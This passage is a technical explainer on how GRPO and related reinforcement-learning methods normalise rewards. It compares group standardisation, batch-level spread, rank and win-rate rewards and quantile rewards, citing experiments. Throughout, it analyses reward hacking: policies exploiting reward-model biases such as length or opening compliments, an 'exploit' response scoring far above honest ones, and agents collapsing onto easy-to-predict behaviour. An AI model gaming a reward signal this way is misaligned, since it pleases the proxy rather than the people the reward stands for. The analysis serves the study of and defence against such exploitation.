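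Statisticians use the same function to stabilise variance. A success rate estimated from G attempts has variance p(1 − p)/G, which depends on p. On the arcsine scale, the variance is about 1/G for both easy and hard prompts.

Dividing by the group's spread also makes the same improvement in success rate count more on very easy or very hard prompts than on those in between. The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 4.6 at a success rate of 5 or 95 per cent, and about 10 at 1 or 99 per cent. Raising the success rate from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.020 to the objective, while raising it from 5 to 6 per cent adds 0.044. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the Dr. GRPO paper, calls this effect question-level difficulty bias.

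Very hard prompts still do not get the largest updates, because a small change in the policy barely affects a success rate near zero. In a model where a single parameter controls each prompt's log-odds of success, the mean-centred update for a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate is about a fifth of the update for one at 50 per cent. Dividing by the group's spread raises that fraction to a little under a half.

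Small groups weaken the bias further. If all the responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the group has no effect on the update. For a prompt with success rate p and a group of G responses, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about two in three when p is 5 per cent and G is eight. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using recorded success rates from a small Llama model. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent would get 24.7 per cent of the total update with the division and 13.9 per cent without it. When they simulated training with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 per cent.

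The division also seemed to help in that simulation, where the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with it and 0.88 without it. But the simulation used no language model and gave each of its 6,000 prompts a separate parameter, so learning one prompt could not help or harm another. The division also makes every update step at least twice as large in this simulation, which could account for part of the difference. Bay and Yearick present the division as a choice between raising overall accuracy and putting more pressure on hard prompts.

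Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not correct every distortion that comes from small groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied the groups that remain once the unanimous ones are dropped. If the model answers a prompt correctly 5 per cent of the time, each remaining group of eight still contains at least one correct answer. The group's mean is therefore at least 12.5 per cent, which makes a correct answer's lead over the mean too small. They prove that, for such hard prompts, the advantage is still biased in the same direction after the division. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct answer would have an advantage of 4.36, but in a group of eight its advantage is at most 2.65.

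A preference reward model has no success rate, but the division still weights each prompt by one over the spread of its responses' scores. Each point of reward therefore gets the most weight on prompts whose responses the reward model scores almost equally.

### How the size of a gap disappears

Suppose k of the G responses share a higher score and the rest tie at a score δ lower. The better responses are then δ(G − k)/G above the group mean, and the standard deviation is δ√(k(G − k))/G. Dividing the first by the second gives

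A = √((G − k)/k)

for each better response and −√(k/(G − k)) for each of the others. The gap δ has cancelled. If one response out of eight scores higher than the rest, its advantage is 2.65 whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it is often around one millionth, too small to affect a gap of 0.01.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward lead of 0.01 means that people would prefer the better response 50.25 per cent of the time, and a lead of 10 means they would prefer it almost always. GRPO reinforces the better response equally in both cases because it divides by the group's spread. The Pref-GRPO paper, which is about image generation, calls the inflated difference an "illusory advantage".

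Reward models have small, systematic preferences as well as large errors, and dividing by the group's spread can amplify those preferences enough for the policy to exploit them. If eight answers are equally good and the reward model slightly favours longer ones, most of the spread in their rewards comes from length, and the division produces advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. The problem may grow during training. As the policy learns to answer a prompt well every time, real differences in quality shrink, and the reward model's preferences could account for more of the remaining spread.

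Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped the division for this reason in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained models on instructions, writing and decision support with a graded reward between 0 and 1 that combined a language model's checklist judgements, its overall score and programmatic checks. They point out that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 reflect a much larger difference in quality than 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, yet standardisation gives both groups the same advantages. They instead multiply the mean-centred reward by 6, which gives the same advantages as standardisation in a group whose standard deviation is about 0.17, smaller ones in tighter groups and larger ones in wider groups.

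They tested the choice in a diagnostic run on a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping all other settings fixed. The versions with and without the division progressed similarly at first, but the one without it then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both on the training reward and on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The evidence is limited to a pair of training curves, and the run used a different judge from the paper's main experiments. The IFEval result is still some evidence of real improvement, since faster growth in the training reward alone could have come from exploiting the judge.

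### Overconfident predictions

Discarding the size of reward gaps is especially harmful when rare large losses should balance frequent small gains. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, where they trained models to predict the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest for a truthful prediction.

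Dividing by the group's spread can push a model towards overconfidence. Suppose an event happens 80 per cent of the time and the group contains two predictions, 0.75 and 0.85. The prediction of 0.85 earns 0.125 more than the other when the event happens and 0.511 less when it does not. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the gain and loss almost cancel (0.100 against 0.102), so training on mean-centred rewards barely favours either prediction. After division, the better prediction in each group has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Because 0.85 scores higher 80 per cent of the time, its average advantage is +0.6, and training moves the model towards it.

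Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a minimal model that chose one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 categories of question. With GRPO, it settled on 0.01, the lowest option, whenever the true probability was below one half, and on 0.99 whenever it was above. They then used results from a real experiment to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disabling one gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular measurement. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

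| Method | Calibration error, minimal model | Calibration error, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

The accuracy column does not reveal the problem because it measures only whether the prediction fell on the correct side of one half. Bereket and Leskovec also varied the clipping in the minimal model and found that it made almost no difference. The division is therefore the likely cause, and the clean comparison between GRPO with and without it supports this.

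The same arithmetic can encourage or discourage reward-model exploitation. Consider a habit that the policy tends to learn across all prompts at once, such as opening with a compliment. Suppose the reward model correctly deducts 0.3 points for the habit on four prompts out of five, but a flaw makes it add 5.8 points on the fifth. Suppose also that half the responses in each group have the habit and that they are otherwise alike. The habit's average effect on the raw score is +0.92, so mean-centred training reinforces it. Dividing by the group's spread turns the effect on each prompt into +1 or −1, so the average becomes −0.6 and training suppresses the habit.

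If the reward model instead adds an undeserved 0.3 on four prompts out of five and rightly subtracts 5.8 on the fifth, mean-centred training suppresses the habit, but dividing by the group's spread reinforces it. In this simplified setting, the division protects against large errors on a few prompts but makes training more vulnerable to small errors on many.

### Small rewards that take over training

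The most severe failures attributed to dividing by the group's spread come from shaped rewards, where a developer adds a small term to the main reward to guide learning. These terms are written by hand and computed by a program, so the experiments do not involve a preference model, but researchers can identify the misleading part of the reward exactly and remove it.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out household tasks in up to 50 steps. Success earned a reward of 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction. The agent received an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in this score from one step to the next. Over an episode, the changes add up to the last score minus the first, so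 the extra reward could never total more than 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

The protection fails when all the attempts in a group fail. The task reward is then the same for all of them and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. If s is the total change in an attempt's prediction score and λ is the coefficient (here 0.1), what remains is

(λs − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s).

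The coefficient cancels, so making the extra reward smaller does not reduce its effect. This holds only while predictions account for most of the spread, because a penalty for invalid actions also varied between attempts. The software increased the effect by standardising all of a group's steps together, up to 200 at a time, which allows much larger advantages than a group of four would. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the spread.

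The agent then drifted towards familiar situations, which are easier to predict, and completed fewer tasks. That produced more groups in which every attempt failed. In those groups only prediction affected the updates, which reinforced the drift. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all ended with perfect predictions, episodes that ran to the 50-step limit and no successes. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise does not simply stay in a dark room.

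The controls for the 4-billion-parameter model separate the possible causes. Each final model played 140 games.

| Prediction reward | Division by the group's spread | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | 52.9% |
| No | No | 57.9% |
| Yes | Yes, but without the groups where all attempts failed | 40.7% |

Removing the division or the all-failure groups prevented the collapse, but cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not. Removing the division after the collapse did not reverse it, and success stayed at zero in all 11 later tests. As a control, Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success in the tests during training fell to 23.4 per cent, about half the usual level, but the agent did not collapse. Amplified noise was therefore harmful, but much less so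 than an amplified reward that the agent could learn to earn.

Ge and colleagues (2026) defend the division as a way of adapting the step size, but Wang's results limit that defence when a tiny term supplies most of the spread. The differences between the healthy runs deserve little weight because most conditions had one run and each figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The collapse is far outside that range and also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop. All the runs used Qwen3 models and the same prediction-reward design.

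### Filtering out uninformative groups

If groups in which every attempt fails cause the trouble, discarding them seems an obvious remedy. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, already does this for another reason. With right-or-wrong rewards, groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong contribute nothing to the update, so DAPO discards them and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Bay and Yearick estimate that such groups would make up 44 per cent of groups of eight on the Big-Math problems.

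With a shaped reward, the filter works only if it compares the right number. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, studied an option in verl, a widely used training library, that lets developers choose this number. DAPO's published recipe uses correctness. If a developer chooses the total score instead, the filter keeps failed answers whose shaped rewards differ slightly. Yu calls the resulting advantages "phantom advantages".

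Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3, so the shortest wrong answers earned more than the longer ones. In a typical group of only wrong answers, rewards ran from −0.30 to −0.05. Dividing by the group's spread turned these into advantages of about ±1.4. Without the division, they would have been about ±0.12, much smaller than the ±0.7 in groups that mixed right and wrong answers. The table gives accuracy after 40 steps, which started at about 0.715.

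| Groups excluded from the update | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.718 |
| Equal total scores | 0.040 | 0.747 |
| All correct or all wrong | 0.754 | 0.738 |

In the two failing conditions, answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. The results with the division are averages of four runs, while those without it come from single runs. The pattern recurred in single runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, where dividing gave an accuracy of zero and not dividing gave 0.675, both with no filter.

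These experiments set the unwanted advantages to zero and did not refill the batch, so Yu repeated the comparison with verl's DAPO trainer. When the trainer filtered by correctness, it needed extra samples in 29 of 40 steps, and accuracy rose from 0.714 to 0.763. With filtering by total score, it never needed extra samples, and accuracy fell from 0.716 to 0.160. The software gave no warning that the filter was passing groups with no correct answers.

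Amplification did not always cause a collapse. When Yu reversed the length term so that long wrong answers scored best, accuracy stayed between 0.736 and 0.754 in all three conditions. A reward for correctly formatted wrong answers also did no visible damage in 40 steps. A model can write at length or follow a format and still solve the problem, but it cannot fit much reasoning into a few tokens. The harm from the division therefore depends on which behaviour the small term favours.

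DAPO's filter removes almost nothing when a preference model assigns the scores, because two different responses rarely get exactly the same score. A developer could instead discard groups with a small spread, but would have to decide how small a spread carries no information. The developer would also lack the separate record of success that was available in both studies. Those studies show that dividing by the spread can magnify a misleading signal when the useful one is constant within a group, but they do not show how often a preference model produces such groups.

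### A group mean with a batch-level spread

A compromise keeps the group mean and takes the standard deviation over the whole batch:

A = (r − group mean) / (standard deviation of r − group mean across the batch).

Every prompt in the batch now has the same divisor, so a gap of 0.01 stays a thousand times smaller than a gap of 10. Changing the units of the reward still has no effect. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed this rule for tasks with several responses per prompt, along with a version that samples one response per prompt and takes both the mean and the standard deviation from the batch.

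One objection to dividing by the group's standard deviation is that it depends on the same few rewards as the numerator, which biases the estimate. Another is that advantages become extremely large when the responses get similar scores. The second objection is overstated. The numerator shrinks along with the standard deviation, so an advantage in a group of eight never exceeds 2.65. The more serious problem is that trivial differences in reward produce advantages as large as those from important differences.

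The compromise also gives up the protection against extreme scores. Suppose a batch contains the example group and 127 groups of honest answers scoring from 1.0 to 2.4. The standard deviation across the batch is about 0.49, so the exploit's advantage is 5.6 / 0.49, or about 11, compared with 2.61 under group standardisation. Dividing by the batch's spread is safer when the reward model makes many small errors, but riskier when it occasionally makes a huge one, unless the developer bounds the reward first.

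Most of the evidence for this compromise comes from reasoning tasks with automatic checks. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python. The compromise averaged 24.1 per cent across several competitions, compared with 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. Their version also used a different estimate of the KL penalty, so the division may not explain the whole difference. They report that *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which introduced LitePPO, found training more stable with a batch-level standard deviation. They also cite ScaleRL, a much larger study, which found the batch-level version only slightly better than GRPO's.

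Wang tested the batch-level approach on the prediction reward that had made the GRPO agents collapse. This time the agent did not collapse. It reached 48.4 per cent, against 55.2 per cent for the same algorithm without the prediction reward. This was a single run, but it suggests that the danger comes from dividing by each group's own spread, not from standardisation in general.

Hu and colleagues also ran one experiment with a preference reward model they had trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. They used the single-response version of REINFORCE++, so the experiment did not test the compromise. On a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, GRPO 46.8 and RLOO, which does not divide by any spread, 44.6. GRPO's reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both rose faster, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. The nearly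 equal scores of GRPO and REINFORCE++ do not support that interpretation. REINFORCE++ also sampled one response per prompt where GRPO sampled four, and it placed the KL penalty inside the reward. Either difference could have changed how fast the policy moved.

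## Keeping only the order of the responses

Group standardisation keeps the relative distances between a group's scores, so the lone 8.0 in the example group still accounts for most of the update. A rank transform discards those distances. It sorts the responses by score and gives each a fixed value for its place, so the 8.0 has no more influence than a 2.3 would have had. Evolution strategies, which optimise by trying random variations and favouring those that score best, have long used ranks in the same way, a technique called fitness shaping.

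The argument for keeping only the order of a preference reward model's scores starts from its training data, which record which response people preferred but not by how much. The usual accuracy test also checks only the order. Developers therefore have a good deal of direct evidence about the order of the scores but very little about the size of the gaps between them.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, add an argument from the training loss. For a pair with score gap δ, the derivative of −log σ(δ) is σ(δ) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss, so the loss sets no limit on the gap. This holds only for pairs on which the labels agree. If people split 70 to 30 over some kind of pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and rises if the gap widens further. Gaps that keep growing should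 therefore appear mainly in clear-cut cases, where a large score difference gives the right order but little information about how much better one response is.

Ranks also resist outliers. Changing the 8.0 to 800 leaves every rank in the example group as it was.

### The GOPO rule

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, turn this argument into an algorithm, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. It keeps the rest of GRPO and changes only the advantage:

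A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1),

where the highest-scoring response has rank 1. The best response always gets +2, the worst always gets −2, and the others lie between them at equal distances. With eight responses, each place is worth 4/7, or about 0.57.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Group standardisation | −0.65 | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.37 | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.09 | +2.61 |
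| Rank (GOPO) | −2.00 | −1.43 | −0.86 | −0.29 | +0.29 | +0.86 | +1.43 | +2.00 |

The three best honest responses now have positive advantages, whereas standardisation gave all seven honest responses negative ones. If the exploit's gold reward is 0.5, as assumed earlier, standardisation gives five of the eight advantages the wrong sign, and the rank rule gives only two the wrong sign, for the exploit and response 4. If the eighth response is instead a good one with a true reward of 2.4, so that the 8.0 is wrong only in magnitude, the rank rule gets every sign right.

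The exploit also accounts for a smaller share of the group's squared advantages, 29 per cent under the rank rule compared with 85 per cent under standardisation. It still gets the largest push upwards, because ranks preserve the reward model's ordering errors. The honest responses also benefit only while the exploit is rare. Once it appears in four of the eight responses, the exploits take the top four places and every honest response has a negative advantage again.

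### The experiments

Choi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), chatting (UltraChat) and following instructions. Rewards came from Skywork, an open preference model with 8 billion parameters, except that another reward model, QRM, scored the smallest Qwen3 model's chat responses.

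For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared a response from the GOPO policy with one from the GRPO policy. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won a majority of them won the comparison. The win rates in the third column are averages over all the reported checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, which set how random the policy's output is. The last two columns compare the final GRPO policy with an early GOPO checkpoint, the one at which GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward (the average reward-model score on held-out prompts).

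| Policy | Task | GOPO's win rate at equal steps | Step at which GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward | Win rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | TL;DR | 0.55 | 250 | 0.52 |
| 4B | TL;DR | 0.53 | 125 | 0.50 |
| 8B | TL;DR | 0.57 | 100 | 0.52 |
| 1.7B | UltraChat | 0.51 | not reported | not reported |
| 4B | UltraChat | 0.53 | 175 | 0.52 |
| 8B | UltraChat | 0.53 | 125 | 0.53 |

Individual win rates at equal steps ranged from 0.46 to 0.62, and most were above 0.5. Training and validation rewards were higher with GOPO throughout. Choi and colleagues say that GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it did so at step 100 of 200 on TL;DR and step 125 of 200 on UltraChat.

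On IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark that a program can check, the smallest model's best GOPO checkpoint scored higher than its best GRPO checkpoint and came earlier in training. This result does not depend on a judge's preferences, so it is some evidence that the improvement is real.

### Robustness or speed

GOPO might produce these results because ranks make the policy less likely to exploit the reward model, or because it trains faster. If it trains faster, its policy has learned more than the one it is compared with at the same step.

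A theorem in the paper supports the second explanation. An update adds up the responses' gradients, each multiplied by its advantage, so its random error grows with the average squared advantage. Standardisation fixes that average at 1. GOPO's average is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)),

which is 2.22 for groups of four, 1.71 for groups of eight and close to 1.33 for very large groups. Under the theorem's assumptions, the expected squared noise in GOPO's updates is larger than in GRPO's by this factor. Choi and colleagues connect it to their finding that GOPO's KL divergence from the starting model grows faster.

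Most of this follows from the choice of +2 and −2 as the end points. With a range of about ±1.53, GOPO's squared advantages would add up to the same total as GRPO's, but Choi and colleagues report no run with that range. For the eight honest answers, whose scores are evenly spaced from 1.0 to 2.4, GOPO's advantages are all 1.31 times GRPO's, and in a group of two they are twice GRPO's. The two sets of advantages differ by more than a constant factor only when the scores are unevenly spaced.

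The Adam optimiser cancels most of the effect of a constant factor like this, but larger advantages still weaken GRPO's KL penalty, which lets the policy move further.

The rule for ending the runs adds to the problem. The researchers trained the smallest model for 500 steps and stopped the larger ones once the GOPO policy had reached the same KL divergence as the smallest. They ran GRPO for the same number of steps, after which its policy had diverged less. The paper does not compare the two methods at equal divergence, which would separate speed from robustness.

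The win rates at matched validation reward come closer to a test. Validation reward is a proxy reward, because it comes from the same reward model that supplied the training signal. If ranks reduced exploitation, a GOPO policy should be better than a GRPO policy with the same proxy reward, because less of its score would come from the reward model's errors. GPT-5 preferred the GOPO policy 50 to 53 per cent of the time, so any such advantage was small in these runs, and faster training explains most of the result.

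The runs may also have been too short, or the reward models too good, for exploitation to matter. Comparing two trained policies cannot show whether both have become worse than the model they started from. A direct test would be to continue training until GRPO's gold reward fell, and then check whether GOPO's fell later or at a greater divergence.

Choi and colleagues also claim that GOPO has an advantage in large groups. They prove that its update never exceeds 2C, where C is the largest possible gradient from one response, and they give GRPO a bound that grows with the square root of log G, where G is the group size. They conclude that GRPO's updates tend to grow with the group size, but the GRPO bound is loose. The average absolute value of a set of numbers is at most the square root of their average square, which is 1 for standardised advantages, so GRPO's update never exceeds C for any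 group size.

### What near ties cost

The argument for ranks is that the order of the rewards is reliable and the gaps between them are not, but the size of a gap is also the reward model's estimate of how reliable the order is. A rank transform treats the order as equally certain whether one response leads another by 0.06, which is close to a coin toss, or by 5, which is close to certainty.

Suppose seven good responses score 2.00, 2.01 and so on up to 2.06, and an eighth, which is bad, scores −3.

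| Reward | −3 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standardisation | −2.65 | +0.36 | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.39 | +0.40 |
| Rank (GOPO) | −2.00 | −1.43 | −0.86 | −0.29 | +0.29 | +0.86 | +1.43 | +2.00 |

Standardisation discourages the bad response and encourages the other seven about equally. The rank rule also discourages three of the good responses, one of them almost as strongly as the bad one, because it discards the gaps between rewards, which were informative here.

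Choi and colleagues deliberately amplify small differences because they consider them "small but reliable". If differences in near ties are pure noise, the errors partly cancel over many groups and mostly slow training. A consistent preference, such as a slight one for longer answers, does not cancel. Standardisation amplifies such a preference when the whole group is nearly tied, while the rank rule amplifies it even when the group also contains a real difference.

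Ranks are therefore most useful when the reward model orders close responses well but occasionally gives a score that is far too high or too low. They are a poor choice when the gaps between its scores are sensible but it has a weak, persistent bias. Developers rarely know which kind of reward model they have, because the usual accuracy test mixes close pairs of responses with easy ones.

### Win rates and the illusory advantage

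Another way to express a rank is as a win rate, the share of the other responses in the group that a response beats:

w = (G − rank) / (G − 1).

GOPO's advantage is 4(w − ½), where w is a response's win rate within its group, so the advantage is just the win rate shifted and rescaled. A win rate is a different signal if it comes from a model comparing two responses side by side rather than scoring each one alone.

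Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used this approach for image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. When they trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on scores from a model called UnifiedReward, the scores rose while the pictures grew unnaturally dark. With another scoring model, HPSv2, the pictures became severely oversaturated from about step 160. Semantic accuracy on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, fell from 61.3 to 58.8, below the untrained model. Three other learned measures of image quality, two of them trained on human preferences, failed to detect the damage and rose during the same run.

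They attribute these failures to the illusory advantage that appears when GRPO divides by a very small spread in scores. Both scoring models give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, so the policy learns whatever trivial feature separates the images. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than the other model's, and the run that used them deteriorated sooner.

Their remedy uses a model trained to choose between two images to compare every pair in a group, then takes each image's win rate as its reward. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons and a group of sixteen needs 120. In their timing test, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 instead of 5 for groups of sixteen. The policy trained on win rates scored 69.5 on UniGenBench, compared with 63.6 for one trained on UnifiedReward scores, with the largest gains in rendering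 text and in prompts that need logical reasoning. Randomly reversing a tenth of the comparisons lowered the score only to 67.9, but this does not test the effect of a consistent bias in the comparison model.

The proposed explanation is incomplete because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation. When eight images have eight different win rates, that standard deviation is always 0.33, so the best image gets +1.53 and the worst −1.53, even if all eight are practically identical. Win rates spread the rewards out before the division, but they magnify trivial differences just as much. If the method does less harm in near ties, this must be because the comparison model judges close pairs better, or because its mistakes are less consistent.

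### Ranking the old scores or buying a better judge

To separate these effects, Wang, Li and colleagues ran a version that converted the UnifiedReward scores themselves into win rates, which keeps the original judge but discards the gaps between scores. This test is cleaner than the GOPO experiments because both versions use standardisation, so their squared advantages have the same sum.

Niu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for writing. Their framework, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), has a version for tasks without checkable answers in which the reward is

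(lowest rank − rank) / (lowest rank − 1).

When all the responses are ranked together, this is again the within-group win rate. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on raw scores from two preference models, Skywork and URM, and then on the ranks of those scores. They also trained their own model, which reads four responses together and ranks them. An open critic model graded the results on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

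| Scoring model and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks of the same scores | Trained with a comparative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, UniGenBench | 61.3 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| UnifiedReward, GenEval | 62.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| Skywork, WritingBench | 70.9 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| URM, WritingBench | 70.9 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 81.3 |

Ranking the same scores added between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Replacing the scoring model with one that compares responses directly added another 2.4 to 7.7. Most of the improvement that these papers report for relative rewards therefore comes from the new model, which provides information that the old scores did not contain. Its WritingBench result is very large and was graded only by an automatic critic, so human evaluation would be valuable.

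Wang, Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their comparison, calling the relative objective the key stabilising factor. In their sample images from training, ranking the UnifiedReward scores largely prevented the dark drift. This suggests some protection, possibly because ranks limit the influence of a few images with unusually high scores, as in the example group. But the benchmark results show little sign of it, and the policy trained on ranks ended with a slightly higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained to maximise that score (3.20 against 3.14). Both policies also beat the starting model on every benchmark at the checkpoints measured, so these results do not show a collapse that ranks avoided.

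RLRR's version for mathematics is another warning against crediting the order too quickly. A program marks each answer 1 or 0, and the reward becomes

mark + τ × tanh(lowest rank / rank − 1),

with τ = 0.1. The second term is less than 0.1, so a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one. It separates answers that share a mark, which lets the policy learn from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

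This could cause the problem that Yu found with length penalties, where a small extra term dominates the update in groups of wrong answers. Niu and colleagues guard against it by clipping advantages to at most 0.001 for wrong answers and at least −0.001 for right ones. In a group of wrong answers, the update can therefore discourage the lower-ranked ones but hardly encourages any.

They then tested how much the ranking model contributed by replacing its order with a random one, while still placing every right answer above every wrong one. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 36.3 per cent with GRPO, 37.5 with random ranks and 38.0 with the ranking model, so random ranks kept about 70 per cent of the gain. On eight mathematics benchmarks, RLRR led GRPO by 1.0 point with groups of eight, but the two tied at 55.4 per cent with groups of sixteen. Niu and colleagues attribute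 this to GRPO being unable to use groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which are rarer when groups are larger.

Their theoretical case for ranks is weaker than their outlier argument. It relies on the same variance limit of 1/4 that applies to PAR, and GRPO's standardisation removes that limit by rescaling the variance in every group to 1. The fixed spacing between ranks remains after standardisation and prevents one response from taking nearly all of the group's weight.

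### A contest without a fixed goal

Each comparison within a group produces one winner and one loser, so the group's win rates always average one half. The average stays the same as the policy improves, because the responses being compared all improve together. The average reward therefore cannot measure progress, and training cannot be maximising it.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO does with rewards like this. The usual justification for subtracting the group mean assumes that a response's reward depends on that response alone. If it also depends on the rest of the group, then changing one response changes the others' rewards, and hence the mean. They prove that the mean-centred update then moves along the gradient of

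(a response's own expected reward) − (the total expected reward of its groupmates) / (G − 1).

Under this rule, a response gains by beating the others in its group, whether or not the group as a whole does better. With win rates, the other responses together lose exactly what that response gains, so the second term reinforces the first. GRPO multiplies the win-rate signal by G/(G − 1), or 8/7 for a group of eight, even though that signal cannot change the group's average.

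This need not be harmful, since it is sensible to encourage a response that beats most of the policy's current output. If a single score determines every comparison, the highest-scoring response keeps becoming more likely. But a model that compares pairs directly can be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For groups larger than two, Gao, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward with this kind of win-or-lose component can produce an update that is not the gradient of any objective. With cyclic preferences, training can move from A to C to B and back to A without making progress.

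Their experiments concern rewards for diversity, where the group's average does matter. In one, a model had to reproduce how people in different countries answer survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the most common answer, as the theory predicted, and the squared error against the human answers rose from 0.20 to 0.49. An estimator that credits each response with its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08. This correction would not work for win rates, because their total is constant. No response can change it, so every advantage would be zero.

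The ranks are also recomputed at every step. Once the policy's responses average 8 points, one that scores 12 gets +2 and one that scores 7 may get −2, just as responses scoring 2.2 and 1.0 might have done at the beginning. In the PPO experiments of Fu and colleagues, limits that moved with the policy failed to prevent exploitation, while a limit fixed by the starting model's responses succeeded. Within-group ranks also move with the policy, so they restrict how much one response can gain in one update but not how far the scores can climb over a whole run.

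### Ranking against the starting model

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) also uses ranks, but it always ranks a new response against the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Its reward is the share of those responses that score no higher than the new one. Developers estimate this share by sampling reference responses, as they do for PAR. For each reference, PAR adds the predicted probability that the new response wins, while QRPO counts a full win however small the lead.

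If scores never tie, the starting model's own quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The exact solution for training with a KL penalty, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used to derive the log-sigmoid, can then be written out in full:

new probability = starting probability × exp(q / β) / Z, with Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1),

where q is the quantile. For most rewards, nobody can calculate Z, because it is an average over every possible response. Here it is the integral of exp(t/β) from 0 to 1. QRPO can therefore train the policy towards the solution one response at a time, without forming groups or pairs.

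The solution also limits how much more likely an exploit can become. No response has a quantile above 1, so none can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the starting model, or about ten times with β = 0.1. With the same penalty, raw scores would multiply the ratio of the exploit's probability to that of the best honest response in the example group by e⁵⁸.

The cap also applies to excellent answers. Every response that beats all the references has a quantile of 1, however good it is, so the reward does not favour the better of two such responses. With ten references per prompt, a response already reaches the cap when it is about as good as the starting model's best of ten.

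## Normalising several rewards separately

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness and safety for a chat model, or accuracy and readability for a translation model. The simplest method is to add the scores and use the total as the reward in GRPO. The argument that rescaling prevents a kind of exploitation is strongest here, because the units of each score are often arbitrary, yet they affect how much it counts in the total.

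### How one reward dominates a sum

Suppose four translations of the same sentence each get a fluency score from 0 to 10 and an accuracy score from 0 to 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Sum, then standardise (GRPO) | −1.39 | −0.45 | +0.59 | +1.24 |
| Standardise each, then add | −0.66 | −0.10 | +1.13 | −0.37 |

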